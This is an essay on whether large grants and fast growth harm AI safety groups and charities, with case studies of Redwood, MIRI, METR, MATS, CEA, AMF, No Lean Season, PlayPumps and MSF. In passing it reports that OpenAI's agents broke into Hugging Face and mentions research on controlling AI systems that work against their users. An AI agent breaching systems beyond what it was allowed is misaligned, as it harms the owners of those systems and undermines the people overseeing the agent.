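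Nohria and Gulati (1997) therefore advised managers to ask how much slack is best, rather than whether it is good or bad. If the same pattern holds for effective altruist and AI safety groups, people who worry about too little money and people who worry about too much may both be right about the teams they know. The best amount of slack for a team of ten researchers is unknown.

*The relationship between organizational slack and innovation* (Terry Mousa and Chowdhury, 2014) found a similar pattern between financial slack and research spending at American listed companies from 1993 to 2011. But a company can spend more on research while discovering less. Innovation may also cause some of the slack, since successful products bring in spare money.

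A young team with its first large grant is more like a startup than a department of a multinational. In *When do startups scale?*, Lee and Kim (2024) used job advertisements to study the effects of premature scaling. They took a startup's first advertisement for a manager or salesperson as the sign that it had begun to scale. Their data covered 6.3 million advertisements from more than 38,000 American startups founded after 2010, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where both researchers work.

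Lee and Kim found that startups that began to expand within six to twelve months of their founding were 20% to 40% more likely to fail than others. If 30% of the others failed, for example, 36% to 42% of the early expanders would. They found no sign that early expanders had a better chance of a successful sale or stock market listing. Early expanders were also less likely to run A/B tests, which compare how users respond to two versions of something. Lee and Kim think that early hiring commits a startup to an idea before it has learned whether the idea works. Lightcone's staff make a similar argument about research groups.

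The pattern doesn't prove that early hiring causes failure, because impatient founders may both hire too soon and make other bad decisions. Lee had run a startup that followed its investors' advice to grow fast and then collapsed, which was a personal reason to suspect a connection. The Strategic Management Society's *Ready to scale your startup?* reports that the result was strongest for platform companies, which connect different groups of users and are supposed to gain most from growing quickly.

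Firms and charities differ in ways that affect how far this applies. A startup may expand early, before competitors can copy its idea. A safety group should generally be pleased if others copy a method that works, so it has less to gain from expanding before testing its approach, unless a deadline is close.

A firm with too much cash can pay dividends to its shareholders, who can invest the money elsewhere. Core and colleagues point out that a charity has no practical way to return old donations and no owners who profit when it is well run. Large donors may watch it closely and often sit on its board, but many donors do neither.

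Failure rates are also less informative for charities. A research group with a large grant can stay open without producing useful results, so a study that counted closures would miss the slowdown that critics of growth describe.

### How to isolate the effect

A funder could get a much better answer by comparing applicants just above and just below a funding cut-off. Suppose it scores applications from 0 to 100 and funds everyone who gets at least 70. Teams that score 70 or 71 should be very similar to teams that score 68 or 69, and both groups are equally likely to have applied after a lucky year. If their results later differ, the grant is the most likely reason. This comparison wasn't possible with the British lottery data because the committees had no fixed cut-off.

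The funder should decide what to measure before it awards the grants. Suitable outcomes include total output, output per person, the time from starting a project to finishing it, and the quality of the work as judged by experts who don't know which teams got grants. If researchers test 20 unrelated outcomes after the fact, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, they have a 64% chance of finding at least one effect that isn't there. Researchers should also follow the teams for at least five years, since the Howard Hughes biologists took four or five years to pull ahead.

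The main obstacle is the number of teams. For a simple comparison of two groups, the number needed in each is roughly

n = 15.7 / d²

Here d is the size of the effect in standard deviations, and the formula gives the number of teams each group needs for an 80% chance of detecting it. An effect of half a standard deviation requires 63 teams in each group, and an effect of a quarter requires about 250. Comparing teams just above and just below a funding cut-off usually requires more. No single AI safety funder is likely to have that many borderline applicants in a year, so several funders would have to pool their records or collect them over many rounds.

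Rejected teams may also find money elsewhere, which would make the grant's effect look smaller than it is. The results would apply to borderline applicants, whereas the largest grants usually go to teams far from the funding cutoff. For those teams, a funder could randomly assign who gets the whole sum at once and who gets it in yearly instalments. Because every team would receive the same total, the comparison would show whether paying it all at once does more harm than paying it gradually.

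The collapse of FTX accidentally created a crude version of the comparison, because some groups had already received their grants while others had been approved but never got the money. But the scandal and the demands for repayment also affected these groups, so comparing them would not isolate the effect of having money.

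## AI safety research groups that received large grants

In mid-2021, Redwood Research, a new AI safety nonprofit in Berkeley, had about six staff and planned to double its technical team every six months. It grew quickly, then lost most of its staff, and by late 2023 had four full-time employees. Its history is one of the closest matches to the pattern that critics of growth describe.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) received far more money from 2017 to 2021 than in earlier years, and later turned from research to public campaigning. METR, which tests AI models, and MATS, which trains new safety researchers, used large grants to expand without a public crisis.

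These four groups aren't a random sample. All of them received large funding and file public accounts, but Redwood and MIRI also attract attention because of their troubles, and METR and MATS because of their success. Four cases can show that a kind of harm happens, or that a large grant doesn't always cause it, but not how common either outcome is. Even if two groups in a random sample of four had slowed down, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all such groups that slow down would run from about 7% to 93%.

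Yearly spending is a better guide to a group's size than income, because a grant for several years can appear in the accounts all at once. Redwood's income was $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024. The spending figures below come from tax filings, as given in ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc*, ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* (METR's full name) and Impala's *MATS RESEARCH INC*:

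| Year | Redwood | MIRI | METR | MATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | | $2.1 million | | |
| 2018 | | $3.7 million | | |
| 2019 | | $6.1 million | | |
| 2020 | | $7.7 million | | |
| 2021 | $2.3 million | $6.8 million | | |
| 2022 | $12.8 million | $5.3 million | | |
| 2023 | $12.6 million | $6.9 million | | |
| 2024 | $2.9 million | $6.5 million | $8.2 million | $2.9 million |

Redwood's figures for 2022 and at least part of 2023 include Constellation, an office it ran for itself and other organisations, so the fall in 2024 exaggerates how much its research shrank. The MATS figure may be too low because, according to MATS's *Financial Transparency*, another nonprofit, BERI, handled the programme's money before MATS became independent.

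### Redwood's first expansion

Shlegeris and Greenblatt, in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, recorded in 2025, go through the group's history from the inside. Buck Shlegeris is now its chief executive and Ryan Greenblatt its chief scientist. Their account, together with figures that outside critics gathered in 2023, gives this rough record of its size:

| When | Staff |
|---|---|
| Mid-2021 | 6 or 7 |
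| January 2022 | about 12 |
| Mid-2022 | about 20, including interns |
| March 2023 | 10 researchers, including people on trial |
| Late 2023 | 4 full-time |
| After July 2024 | 2 |
| 2025 | 12 full-time, plus interns and fellows |

Redwood planned to grow from six people to 96 in two years, but did not keep to that plan. Shlegeris says the plan seemed natural at the time, when money was plentiful, FTX was near its peak, and talented newcomers wanted to work on AI safety. Redwood was also competing with Anthropic for recruits and wanted to become the obvious place for safety researchers to go. Open Philanthropy made a first grant of about $10 million in 2021 and in 2022 recommended another $10.7 million over 18 months. The FTX Future Fund promised $6.6 million more but never paid it.

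Growth also divided Redwood's attention. Within about eighteen months it had taken on two separate lines of research, run a three-week bootcamp for about 40 people, opened the shared office, and brought in 30 to 50 junior people for a temporary research programme. It had split its research because the first project seemed to have gone well, a judgement Shlegeris now thinks was perhaps premature. That project had occupied the whole technical team for six months, and Redwood later apologised for overstating its results in the first announcement.

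At the end of March 2023, an anonymous group published a long critique of Redwood. The group counted just over $21 million in funding, about a third of it for the office, and only two papers accepted at conferences. Around ten people had left. The critics thought Redwood's best paper was no more impressive than one written mainly by two independent researchers or another by two doctoral students. They guessed that Redwood could have produced as much for $4 million to $8 million over two years. They also thought it had too few senior researchers and had devoted 25% to 30% of its spending to scaling up projects before it had a research plan it was confident in.

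The critics put Redwood's funding at 3.5 times that of an academic AI safety centre at Berkeley, but that ratio seems to include the money for the office. Without it, the ratio is about 2.3, and Redwood also paid salaries two to three times as high as academic labs do. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who advised Redwood, objected that any ambitious project that fails can be made to look doomed in hindsight. Counting conference papers also leaves out the bootcamp. Shlegeris thinks that perhaps a majority of its participants now work on AI safety, though many would have done so anyway. The bootcamp was useful to Beth Barnes, who later founded METR.

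But Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive at the time, accepted the main criticism, replying that Redwood's output was too low and that its most important error so far had been "trying to scale up too quickly". Thomas said this had put stress on inexperienced managers and given some staff an unexpectedly bad time. Open Philanthropy had funded the expansion, but two of its senior staff, Ajeya Cotra and Holden Karnofsky, who also sat on Redwood's board, had raised concerns about the pace several times. Thomas called the mistake an unforced error for this reason.

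Thomas had worried that waiting for a clear research plan would mean learning more slowly and turning away people who could contribute, but later thought Redwood had grown too fast partly because it hadn't worked out what kind of research it wanted to produce. Shlegeris and Greenblatt say much the same. Shlegeris concludes that groups should decide what they want to do and be good at before they hire many people. Greenblatt attributes many of the mistakes to poor research judgement, such as not knowing when to give up on a method. A team of six could have made the same mistakes at a lower cost.

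This is good evidence that premature scaling can harm an AI safety group, but much weaker evidence about the effects of bureaucracy. Neither Thomas nor the podcast attributes the low output to layers of management or too many approvals, and Thomas expected a smaller staff to be better managed. The critics also wanted some more formal procedures. They had heard of burnout, abrupt dismissals and trial periods as long as four months, and recommended standard trial periods, a formal review process and a way to make complaints. These procedures would take some time, but replacing staff who leave also takes time.

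The kind of people Redwood hired may have mattered as much as the number. It nearly recruited two experienced researchers, Ethan Perez and Rohin Shah, and Shlegeris thinks either would have made a larger staff work far better. Greenblatt is less sure, because Perez knew less about running this kind of research in 2022 than in 2025. In Cook and colleagues' survey of biology groups, output also depended on both who joined and how many people joined.

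### Redwood after the layoffs

Redwood shrank for several reasons. Many of the staff had been temporary. Others left when its leaders lost faith in one line of research, some because they wanted to and some because Shlegeris wanted them to. Later the leaders considered closing the organisation and joining AI companies, and told staff who asked about job security that there was none. Redwood didn't shrink for lack of money. At the end of 2023 it had net assets of $8.3 million, nearly three times what it spent the next year.

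Redwood produced its best-known work while it was smaller. In 2023 two or three people spent about four months on a paper about how to use AI systems safely even if the systems are working against their users. That took roughly ten person-months, whereas Redwood's first project took at least 36 in its first six months. Greenblatt then got most of the core results of another influential paper in about six weeks of focused work, though finishing the paper took much longer.

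Greenblatt thinks many projects slow down because too many people are involved and end up waiting for one another. He says it is faster for a few people to own almost everything, though not necessarily more efficient on a big project. Shlegeris partly disagrees, pointing out that the 2023 team gained a lot from working on separate parts at the same time. He also thinks the team was lucky to find a setting that was so easy to study.

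The follow-up supports the suspicion that luck played a part. It took 16 or 17 months, about four times as long as the original, even though Redwood was still small. Few people worked on it for much of that time, and at one point only one person worked on it full time. Shlegeris and Greenblatt also blame divided attention, inexperienced staff, turnover, and an experimental set-up that they should have fixed earlier.

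It is hard to attribute Redwood's better results to its smaller size, because other things had changed too. Its leaders had learned from two years of mistakes and had found a research question that suited them. The AI models they were studying had also become more capable, which made some experiments easier. After such a disappointing period, Redwood would probably have improved somewhat even if nobody had left, through regression to the mean.

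By 2025 Redwood had 12 full-time employees and planned to hire more, but it still worried about money. Shlegeris was reluctant to spend $1 million on a dataset, about a third of Redwood's 2024 spending, and thought that two weeks of a staff member's time might halve the price. Greenblatt was tempted to pay the full price and save the time. Saving $500,000 with two weeks' work is an excellent return unless the delay holds up something important. But Shlegeris also admitted fearing that Open Philanthropy might disapprove even of spending that Redwood could defend as sensible. People who worry about a shortage of funding expect this kind of caution from a group that depends on one funder.

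*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported in September 2026 that Redwood was running on a $36 million grant, about twelve times what it spent in 2024, and that Coefficient Giving was funding it. If the grant covers three years, Redwood can spend $12 million a year, close to what it spent in 2022. OpenAI chose Redwood as one of two outside groups to investigate how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This suggests that Redwood is well regarded, but it doesn't show how much work Redwood produces.

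Redwood now has experienced leaders and an established line of research. If it again expands rapidly, to 20 or more people, and stays productive, that would support the view that it grew too early in 2021 rather than too large.

### MIRI's larger budget and change of strategy

MIRI, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000, spent many years looking for a mathematical understanding of how to make very capable AI safe. It spent $1.8 million in 2016. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute general support 2017* (2017) announced $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, about 70% of MIRI's 2016 spending. By 2020, MIRI's spending had more than quadrupled to $7.7 million, and its payroll had grown from $0.9 million to $4.1 million.

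Much of this growth went into new research directions that MIRI had begun in 2017. In 2018 it announced that it was hiring engineers for this research and would keep most results private by default. At the end of 2020 it reported slow progress and said it was considering a change of strategy. Shlegeris, who had worked on this research at MIRI, recalls that MIRI had more or less given up on it by 2021. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, MIRI's core researchers published almost nothing new between 2018 and 2022.

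MIRI's spending rose fourfold and it published almost nothing, but it keeps its results private, so its own admission of slow progress is better evidence of a slowdown than its lack of papers. The order of events is also evidence against blaming the money. Open Philanthropy had "strong reservations" about MIRI's research in 2016, when the group was still small, and wasn't convinced that its approach was better than the alternatives. MIRI's largest yearly income by far, $25.6 million, came in 2021, after it had reported slow progress. Its spending fell that year and again in 2022.

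The money may still have made the failure more expensive. MIRI hired for the new directions before it knew whether they would work, as Redwood did with its early projects. Funders can also take up a group's time. In its write-up of the 2016 grant, Open Philanthropy said it expected to ask for substantially more time from MIRI's staff as its own work on AI grew. MIRI's accounts don't show how much time this took, or whether managers and meetings slowed the research.

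The choice of approach is harder to separate from the difficulty of the problem. If the problem was the main obstacle, other people who attacked it directly should have struggled too, and some did. Shlegeris and Greenblatt recall hoping that ARC, a small theoretical research group, would make great progress within months, but it didn't. Redwood later did better with a narrower question, how to limit the damage if an AI system turns out to be unsafe. Critics of MIRI's approach take this to show that MIRI should have chosen more tractable work. Someone who shares MIRI's view could answer that Redwood succeeded by avoiding the hardest part of the problem.

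By 2024, MIRI had come to consider alignment research, the attempt to give AI systems the right aims, "extremely unlikely to succeed in time", and was campaigning to halt the development of advanced AI. In 2023 it had recruited a new communications team and taken part in a US Senate forum on AI, according to Cause IQ's *Program areas at Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, wrote the book about AI risk that Lightcone helped launch in 2025.

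MIRI was still trying to prevent the same catastrophe, so this was a change of method rather than mission drift. It also shows that a group can change direction after growing. MIRI had 32 employees in 2022, according to Intellispect's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. However, it took about three years to go from reporting slow progress to settling on a new strategy, and a smaller team might have moved faster, as Lightcone's did.

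MIRI paid for most of its change in strategy from savings. From 2022 to 2024 it spent $18.7 million and received only $3.4 million in contributions, according to ProPublica. A group without reserves would have had to persuade donors to support the new strategy first, or might have closed. But reserves would also have let MIRI continue with a bad plan without persuading anyone. At the end of 2024 it had $15.2 million left, enough for a little over two years at that year's rate of spending.

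### METR's growing workload

METR began in 2022 as a team inside ARC and became independent in December 2023. In its first full year on its own, it received $13.6 million and spent $8.2 million, leaving about 40% of its income unspent. Redwood probably spent a similar amount on its own work in 2022, if a third of the $12.8 million it spent that year went to the shared office.

Redwood was still deciding what to study when it received this money. METR already had a definite task, testing new AI models as companies developed them, so it could assign new staff to particular tests, reports or technical work. Evaluators still have to decide which dangers to test for and how, but they find out fairly quickly whether a test works. METR's steadier record is consistent with the idea that growth does less harm once a team knows what it is trying to produce.

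METR was still productive in 2025 and 2026. In March 2025 it published an influential estimate that the length of software tasks that AI models can complete had been doubling about every seven months. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) lists evaluations of the OpenAI models GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and a review of the methods OpenAI used to assess its openly released models. METR was also helping companies write safety policies and had contributed to a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks. In early 2026 it tested how well one AI model can catch another doing something it shouldn't, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

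METR's *June 2026 progress report* describes a larger assessment of the risks from AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. The assessment drew on information from AI companies about how they use agents internally, six benchmarks (four of them METR's own), and eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's infrastructure. In August, METR published an investigation of the Hugging Face breach.

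This list shows that METR kept working, but not whether its output per person rose or fell. Counting reports would be misleading because the June assessment, which covered far more evidence than a test of one model, would count as only one. Better signs of slowing would be a longer wait between a company giving METR access to a model and METR reporting on it, or a fall in the number of tests of similar difficulty that METR finishes per staff member.

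METR's tests aren't equally difficult to produce, because the AI models it tests keep improving. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every seven months, it grows eightfold in 21 months. METR needs longer tasks to find the limits of new models, and it has to pay people to attempt those tasks to compare them with the models. By June 2026, agents could complete some programming tasks that would take a person weeks. METR could become better at its work every year and still produce fewer tests per dollar, and an outsider might wrongly blame its larger staff for the decline.

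METR refuses donations from AI companies' employees, so it can't benefit directly from much of the new wealth at Anthropic. It has a small contract with the European AI Office and makes significant use of free access to companies' models, but it says independent funding has been crucial to pursuing the most promising research. Large philanthropic grants may therefore let METR choose its own work, where a smaller budget might have pushed it towards paid work for the companies it evaluates.

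### MATS and the people it trains

MATS pairs people who want to work on AI safety with experienced researchers who supervise their projects. Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* records two grants totaling $2.4 million in May 2024. A year later, the same funder recommended $23.6 million over two years, according to Longterm Wiki's *MATS Research — General Support*. The site reproduces the funder's description but lists its own check of the entry as failed, so the figure may be wrong. If it is right, the new grant alone provides $11.8 million a year, about four times what MATS reported spending in 2024. MATS has since set up a British company.

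Training programmes can count the people they train, the papers those people write and the jobs they take afterwards. But a programme that receives four times as much money can easily train more people by paying for more places. To tell whether growth is still worthwhile, a donor needs to know what the extra trainees go on to do.

Suppose a programme trains 80 people a year, and 48 of them are still doing useful safety work two years later. It expands to 160 people a year, and 72 of them are still doing such work after two years. The total has risen by half, but the success rate has fallen from 60% to 45%. Adding 80 places produced only 24 more successes, a rate of 30%. The expansion may still be worth its cost, but reporting only the 72 successes would hide the lower rate. The two-year rate for people who joined MATS in 2026 isn't known yet.

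Expansion can also take time from mentors, who don't work for MATS and have their own research to do. Adding trainees means finding more mentors or giving each one more people to supervise. By 2025 Redwood had more interns and MATS fellows than permanent staff, and it was hiring people partly to manage fellows. Shlegeris and Greenblatt say MATS fellows worked on the slow follow-up project, and Greenblatt thinks having people come and go was very inefficient. But many of the people on that project later became productive Redwood staff.

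## Charities and movement organisations that received large sums

It is hard to tell whether a large sum slowed a research group down, because nobody knows exactly how much the group should have produced. It should be easier to tell with a charity that hands out mosquito nets or lends people bus fares, because its results are easier to count. Four of the five organisations compared here do practical work of that kind. The fifth, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), supports the movement itself, and its main trouble was having too many projects.

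### Ten projects for twenty people

The Centre for Effective Altruism began 2019 with 20 staff and ten projects that took up significant staff time, according to *Mistakes we've made*, its public list last updated in January 2024. Three of the projects were conferences or meetings, and three gave out money. The others included an online forum, support for local groups, and Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge a share of their income to charity.

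CEA thinks this spread of projects caused a lack of focus and poor follow-through. Giving What We Can had joined CEA in 2016, and from 2017 the person mainly responsible for it already had a full-time job on something else. That year the pledge form stopped working for two weeks. Staff at EA Grants, one of CEA's grant schemes, sometimes promised grants verbally without fully documenting them, and some recipients waited so long for payment that it added to their financial or career difficulties. CEA also discouraged other people from starting projects by claiming them and then not doing the work. Several times in 2018 it announced grant rounds that it then didn't open, which misled people about whether the movement needed other funders.

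CEA doesn't blame its funding for any of this. It often mentions a lack of staff time, which people who worry about shortage could cite, but it mainly regrets starting too many projects and closing the failures too late. Money probably made this possible without causing it. Twenty people can't run ten projects for years unless donors keep paying, and donors couldn't easily see which projects were failing, since EA Grants never published the assessments it had promised. But CEA also had five chief executives or executive directors between 2016 and 2019, and it kept changing its ideas about what to take on.

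According to a detailed outside critique, CEA made more mistakes than the list shows, and they lasted longer. One example is EA Ventures, which opened in 2015, used a lot of staff and applicant time, and seems to have made only two small grants before closing in 2016. If that is right, CEA's habit of starting too many projects began before the period it describes.

In 2020 the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) stopped taking applications for EA Grants and hired separate leaders for Giving What We Can and EA Funds. By December both projects reported directly to the board. *Things CEA is not doing*, which accompanied CEA's plans for 2021, listed ten kinds of work that CEA would mostly leave to others, including fundraising, career advice and building communities around single causes such as AI safety.

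Max Dalton, CEA's director at the time, wrote in the comments that CEA had been less able to get really good at any one thing while it was doing grantmaking, events and much else. He didn't want it to stay small, and thought it might well pass 40 people, most of them working on the same problem. Another participant, who was founding a nonprofit, replied that whether an organisation has too many goals depends on its size, and gave the example of Apple, which couldn't have started out making watches and speakers but makes them well now. One of Dalton's staff thought a new project would take Dalton's time away from managing the existing ones, which was the better use of it for the moment, though that would change as CEA developed.

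Giving What We Can rebuilt its website and communicated better with members after the split. But it also got its own leader that year, which alone might explain these improvements. The separated projects kept a shared back office, and together the legal entities had over 40 full-time staff and a turnover of more than $20 million. Sharing a back office let each project have its own leader without having to arrange its own payroll, and avoided much of the duplicated administration that critics of small organisations complain about.

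CEA has also suffered from too little bureaucracy. Its community health team, which deals with problems between people in the movement, grew faster than its policies did, and CEA thinks the team responded inadequately to concerns it heard in 2021.

### Eighteen people and $347 million

The Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) buys insecticide-treated bed nets for countries with a lot of malaria. It raised $147.8 million in the year to June 2025 with 14 staff, two of them unpaid, according to its *Annual Report and Financial Statements for the year ended 30 June 2025* (2025). For ten years it had two staff. It now has 18 and raised $347 million in its 2026 financial year, according to its news page headed *Coefficient Giving supports AMF with significant gift*. That is about $19 million per staff member, up from about $11 million a year earlier. Most of the $347 million came from a single grant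 of $276 million, the largest GiveWell has ever made, of which Coefficient Giving supplied $212 million.

AMF can do this because it buys a standard product and other organisations do most of the work. AMF first asks a country's malaria programme whether it lacks money for nets, then agrees with the programme on how to collect and share data, and signs a contract. Government health workers register households and hand out the nets. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where the $276 million will be spent, the Global Fund, a large international health funder, pays part of the cost of shipping and distribution. Independent monitors, whom AMF hires through competitive tenders, later visit a random sample of at least 1.5% of households to check whether people are using the nets.

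AMF prefers a few very large distributions because distributing five million nets takes much the same negotiations and contracts as distributing one million. The Congo grant covers 96 million nets in 31 distributions, about three million each. The headcount of 18 excludes volunteers, firms that work for free and many thousands of Congolese health workers. AMF still has bureaucracy, because its method depends on contracts, registers and repeat visits, but it spends little of the money on its own staff. Central costs have averaged 0.6% of revenue over five years, and a small group of donors pays them separately.

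A small payroll also helps when income swings, as it does in the Charity Commission's *Financial history THE AGAINST MALARIA FOUNDATION*:

| Year to June | Income | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | £77.5 million | £74.0 million |
| 2022 | £99.2 million | £67.4 million |
| 2023 | £45.5 million | £42.2 million |
| 2024 | £69.3 million | £43.4 million |
| 2025 | £113.9 million | £137.2 million |

AMF's income fell by 54% in 2023, but it could respond by agreeing to buy fewer nets. A research institute that spends most of its money on salaries would have had to dismiss staff or draw on its reserves.

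There is little sign so far that the later nets achieve less. AMF expected the 21 million nets it distributed in the year to December 2025 to prevent about 12,000 deaths, or one for every 1,750 nets. It expects the Congo programme to prevent about 70,000, or one for every 1,370. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) gives a similar estimate, with slightly fewer nets preventing 67,000 deaths. These are forecasts based on earlier trials, and AMF puts a margin of 20% on its figure of 12,000. AMF can directly observe whether the nets arrive and whether people sleep under them. In its monitoring, nets cover about 95% of sleeping spaces just after a distribution and between 50% and 65% after 27 months.

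AMF is also slow in that it prefers to have money about three years before it distributes nets, so a gift made today may not protect anyone until 2029. Its output varies widely from year to year. It completed distributions of 7.1 million nets in the year to June 2025 but had 62.6 million scheduled for the following twelve months. Nets per employee in a single year is therefore an unreliable measure of its productivity.

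AMF says it has been a GiveWell top charity every year since 2009, but GiveWell dropped it in 2013 because it didn't think AMF could use more funding effectively in the near term. GiveWell reinstated it in 2014. AMF probably still had only two staff at that time, and staying that small may have had a downside.

AMF now says it could spend $4 billion to $5 billion between 2030 and 2035, which per year is roughly twice its record 2026 income. Coefficient Giving has also promised AMF any shares that Coefficient receives from investing in AI and biosecurity companies. Those shares may take years to sell and could turn out to be worthless. AMF commits to buying nets only when it has the cash, so if the money came late or not at all, it wouldn't be left with promises it couldn't keep, unlike some groups that had planned around FTX's grants.

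### A loan programme that grew tenfold

In northern Bangladesh, many farm labourers have no work and little food in the months before the main rice harvest. Some travel to cities or other farming areas to earn money, but others can't afford the bus fare. The No Lean Season programme offered labourers small interest-free loans for the journey. Evidence Action, a nonprofit that expands programmes with good trial results, ran it through a local partner.

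The first trial, in 2008, was very encouraging. As VoxDev's *The path to scale* (2017) reports, an offer of about $9 raised the share of households that sent someone away to work from 36% to 58%, and people in those households ate roughly an extra meal's worth of calories a day. A second trial in 2014 found even larger effects. The programme then grew from 16,268 households in 2016 to 158,155 in 2017, by the count in GiveWell's *Update on No Lean Season’s top charity status*, and the effect nearly vanished. Mitchell, Mobarak and colleagues (2023), in *Delegation Risk and Implementation at Scale*, compared the rounds:

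| Round | Households offered money | Rise in share sending a migrant |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 1,292 | 22 percentage points |
| 2014, 14% of eligible households in a village | 5,764 in both groups | 25 points |
| 2014, 70% of eligible households | as above | 40 points |
| 2017, original districts | about 158,000 in all districts | 4 points, possibly zero |
| 2018, original districts | about 144,000 in all districts | 12 points |
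| 2018, new districts | as above | no clear effect |

Much of the fall is explained by how the loans were delivered. The partner had planned for about 40,000 loans in 2017 but found far more eligible households than it expected, and most loan officers stopped when they reached their targets. That left about 25 loans for every 100 eligible households. In a typical village, about 35 households in 100 would have sent a migrant without a loan, and they could apply first because their plans were ready. Every loan could therefore have gone to a household that didn't need it. Even if each loan had led a new household to send a migrant, the direct effect would have been a rise in migration of at most 25 percentage points.

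Evidence Action dropped the targets in 2018 and the number of loans rose to nearly 90,000, but loan officers still knew that the partner was unlikely to keep officers who made few loans. Only about half of eligible households remembered getting an offer. Mitchell and colleagues estimate that officers put nearly twice as much effort into households that would have migrated anyway as into those whose plans a loan would change. Officers can't tell which households a loan would sway, and trying to reach them risks wasting time on people who will never go.

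Size mattered mainly through this loss of supervision. Each branch had more than ten times as many eligible households as in the trials, and newly hired officers decided for themselves whom to pursue. In Williamson's terms, a smaller share of the officers' effort served the aims of the people above them. Bryan, Mobarak and colleagues (2019), in *Lessons learned from a scaleup of a seasonal migration RCT in Bangladesh*, likewise warned that administration can weaken a large programme even when the service hardly changes. The large number of migrants didn't drive down wages or take each other's jobs, which had been a more obvious danger of size. If anything, untreated villages surrounded by villages with loans sent slightly more migrants.

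The original estimate was also too high for the programme as it expanded. The trials took place in two districts, and the loans had no clear effect in the six others, even though the people there seemed similar. GiveWell had taken the best result from three trials, because that trial tested the version most like the planned programme, and reduced it by a fifth. One of the other two trials, in 2013, had failed to increase migration, perhaps because of political violence. After the 2017 result, GiveWell halved its estimate of the programme's cost-effectiveness.

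How much each cause contributed is uncertain. Mitchell and colleagues call their draft preliminary, and their evidence on officers' effort comes from what households remembered. Mobarak devised the programme and might prefer to blame its delivery. Severe floods in 2017 may have reduced migration too, though rainfall made little measurable difference.

Large grants had helped the programme grow, but the largest probably didn't pay for the failed expansion. WJCT's *Why This Charity Has Stopped Asking For Money* describes about $11 million raised for the 2017 round. Good Ventures gave $11.5 million because No Lean Season was a GiveWell top charity. It gained that status only in November 2017, when that year's lending was well under way. Earlier money included about $3 million from Good Ventures and $2.57 million described in the Global Innovation Fund's *No Lean Season*. The fund planned to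 reach 30,000 subsidies by the end of 2017 and to work towards 90,000 only if a large trial went well. The trial went badly. The programme still made nearly 90,000 loans the next year, but it had changed its methods and was testing them in another trial.

Evidence Action had another reason for closing the programme besides the failed trial. In early 2019 it heard allegations of bribery connected with the programme's government approval and ended its contract with the partner. Investigators couldn't confirm any bribe. According to Evidence Action's *We’re Shutting Down No Lean Season, Our Seasonal Migration Program*, finding a new partner and rebuilding might have taken one or two years. Evidence Action decided, before seeing the 2018 results, that its other programmes were a better use of the time.

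In late 2018 No Lean Season had enough money for more than two years, but Evidence Action stopped raising funds for it and later closed it. A shortage of money played no part in the decision. According to GiveWell's *Evidence Action is shutting down No Lean Season*, the remaining money that GiveWell had directed went to Evidence Action's deworming programme. The charity had agreed in advance to test No Lean Season and had something better to spend the money on, so spare money did not keep a weak project alive, as critics of abundance fear it will.

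### A merry-go-round that pumped water

PlayPumps had money and publicity before anyone had established how well the pumps worked. Each pump was a merry-go-round that drew up groundwater as children spun it. INSEAD's *Trevor Field and the PlayPump* (2017) explains that donors paid for installation, and advertisements on the water tank were meant to pay for upkeep. In 2006 the US government, the Case Foundation (set up by Jean Case and the AOL co-founder Steve Case) and other donors announced $16.4 million of support. The plan was to install 4,000 pumps in ten African countries by 2010.

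The donors should have worried when the promoters said that one pump could serve 2,500 people and produce up to 1,400 litres an hour. At 15 litres per person per day, those people would need 37,500 litres a day, which would take almost 27 hours of continuous spinning. The Guardian published this calculation in 2009, three years after the announcement. A pump cost about $14,000, several times as much as an ordinary hand pump.

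UNICEF evaluated the pumps in 2007 and found that some schools and villages liked them. Elsewhere, children weren't always there to play, so women had to push the merry-go-round, which many found tiring or embarrassing. Broken pumps could go unrepaired for months, and there was little demand for the advertising in remote villages. The Case Foundation later stopped the expansion, and Jean Case wrote openly about the failure, including in an article excerpted in Giving Compass' *The Value of Acknowledging Philanthropic Failures* (2019).

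The project scaled prematurely but showed little sign of bureaucracy. More managers might even have helped, if they had been assigned to visit the first few hundred pumps. The large gift did harm by attaching a public target to an untested design. Each new installation then counted as progress towards 4,000 pumps, whether or not the village had more water.

### Turning money away after the tsunami

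Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), a medical aid organisation also known as Doctors Without Borders, received a great many donations after the Indian Ocean tsunami of 26 December 2004. Within about ten days, it said it had enough for its tsunami work, stopped accepting donations earmarked for the tsunami, and asked people to give to its general emergency fund instead.

The decision came from the kind of work MSF does. The tsunami killed over 200,000 people but left relatively few who needed surgeons, and local doctors treated many of those. Survivors mostly needed houses, boats and roads. MSF could have learned to build them, but that would have been mission drift in response to a restricted gift. It had already received about €110 million, far more than it could use, and it spent roughly €25 million on tsunami relief in the first year. It then asked donors whether it could use the rest for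 other emergencies. Nearly all who replied agreed, and only about 1% asked for their money back.

Some other French charities objected that the announcement would discourage giving in general. Many of them rebuilt houses, so they had a use for the money that MSF did not. But in 2006 the Tsunami Evaluation Coalition, a group of aid agencies, donors and researchers, reviewed the whole response and found that pressure to spend quickly and visibly had led agencies to make poor use of local people and organisations. It also found that donors had given over $7,000 per person affected by the tsunami, compared with about $3 per person affected by the 2004 floods in Bangladesh.

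MSF's case shows that a charity can refuse earmarked gifts without losing its donors' goodwill, at least if it is famous, has many small donors and can name other emergencies that need help. A group that depends on one funder is in a weaker position to refuse them. It is unknown how MSF would have fared if it had kept accepting such gifts.

### Why some coped better than others

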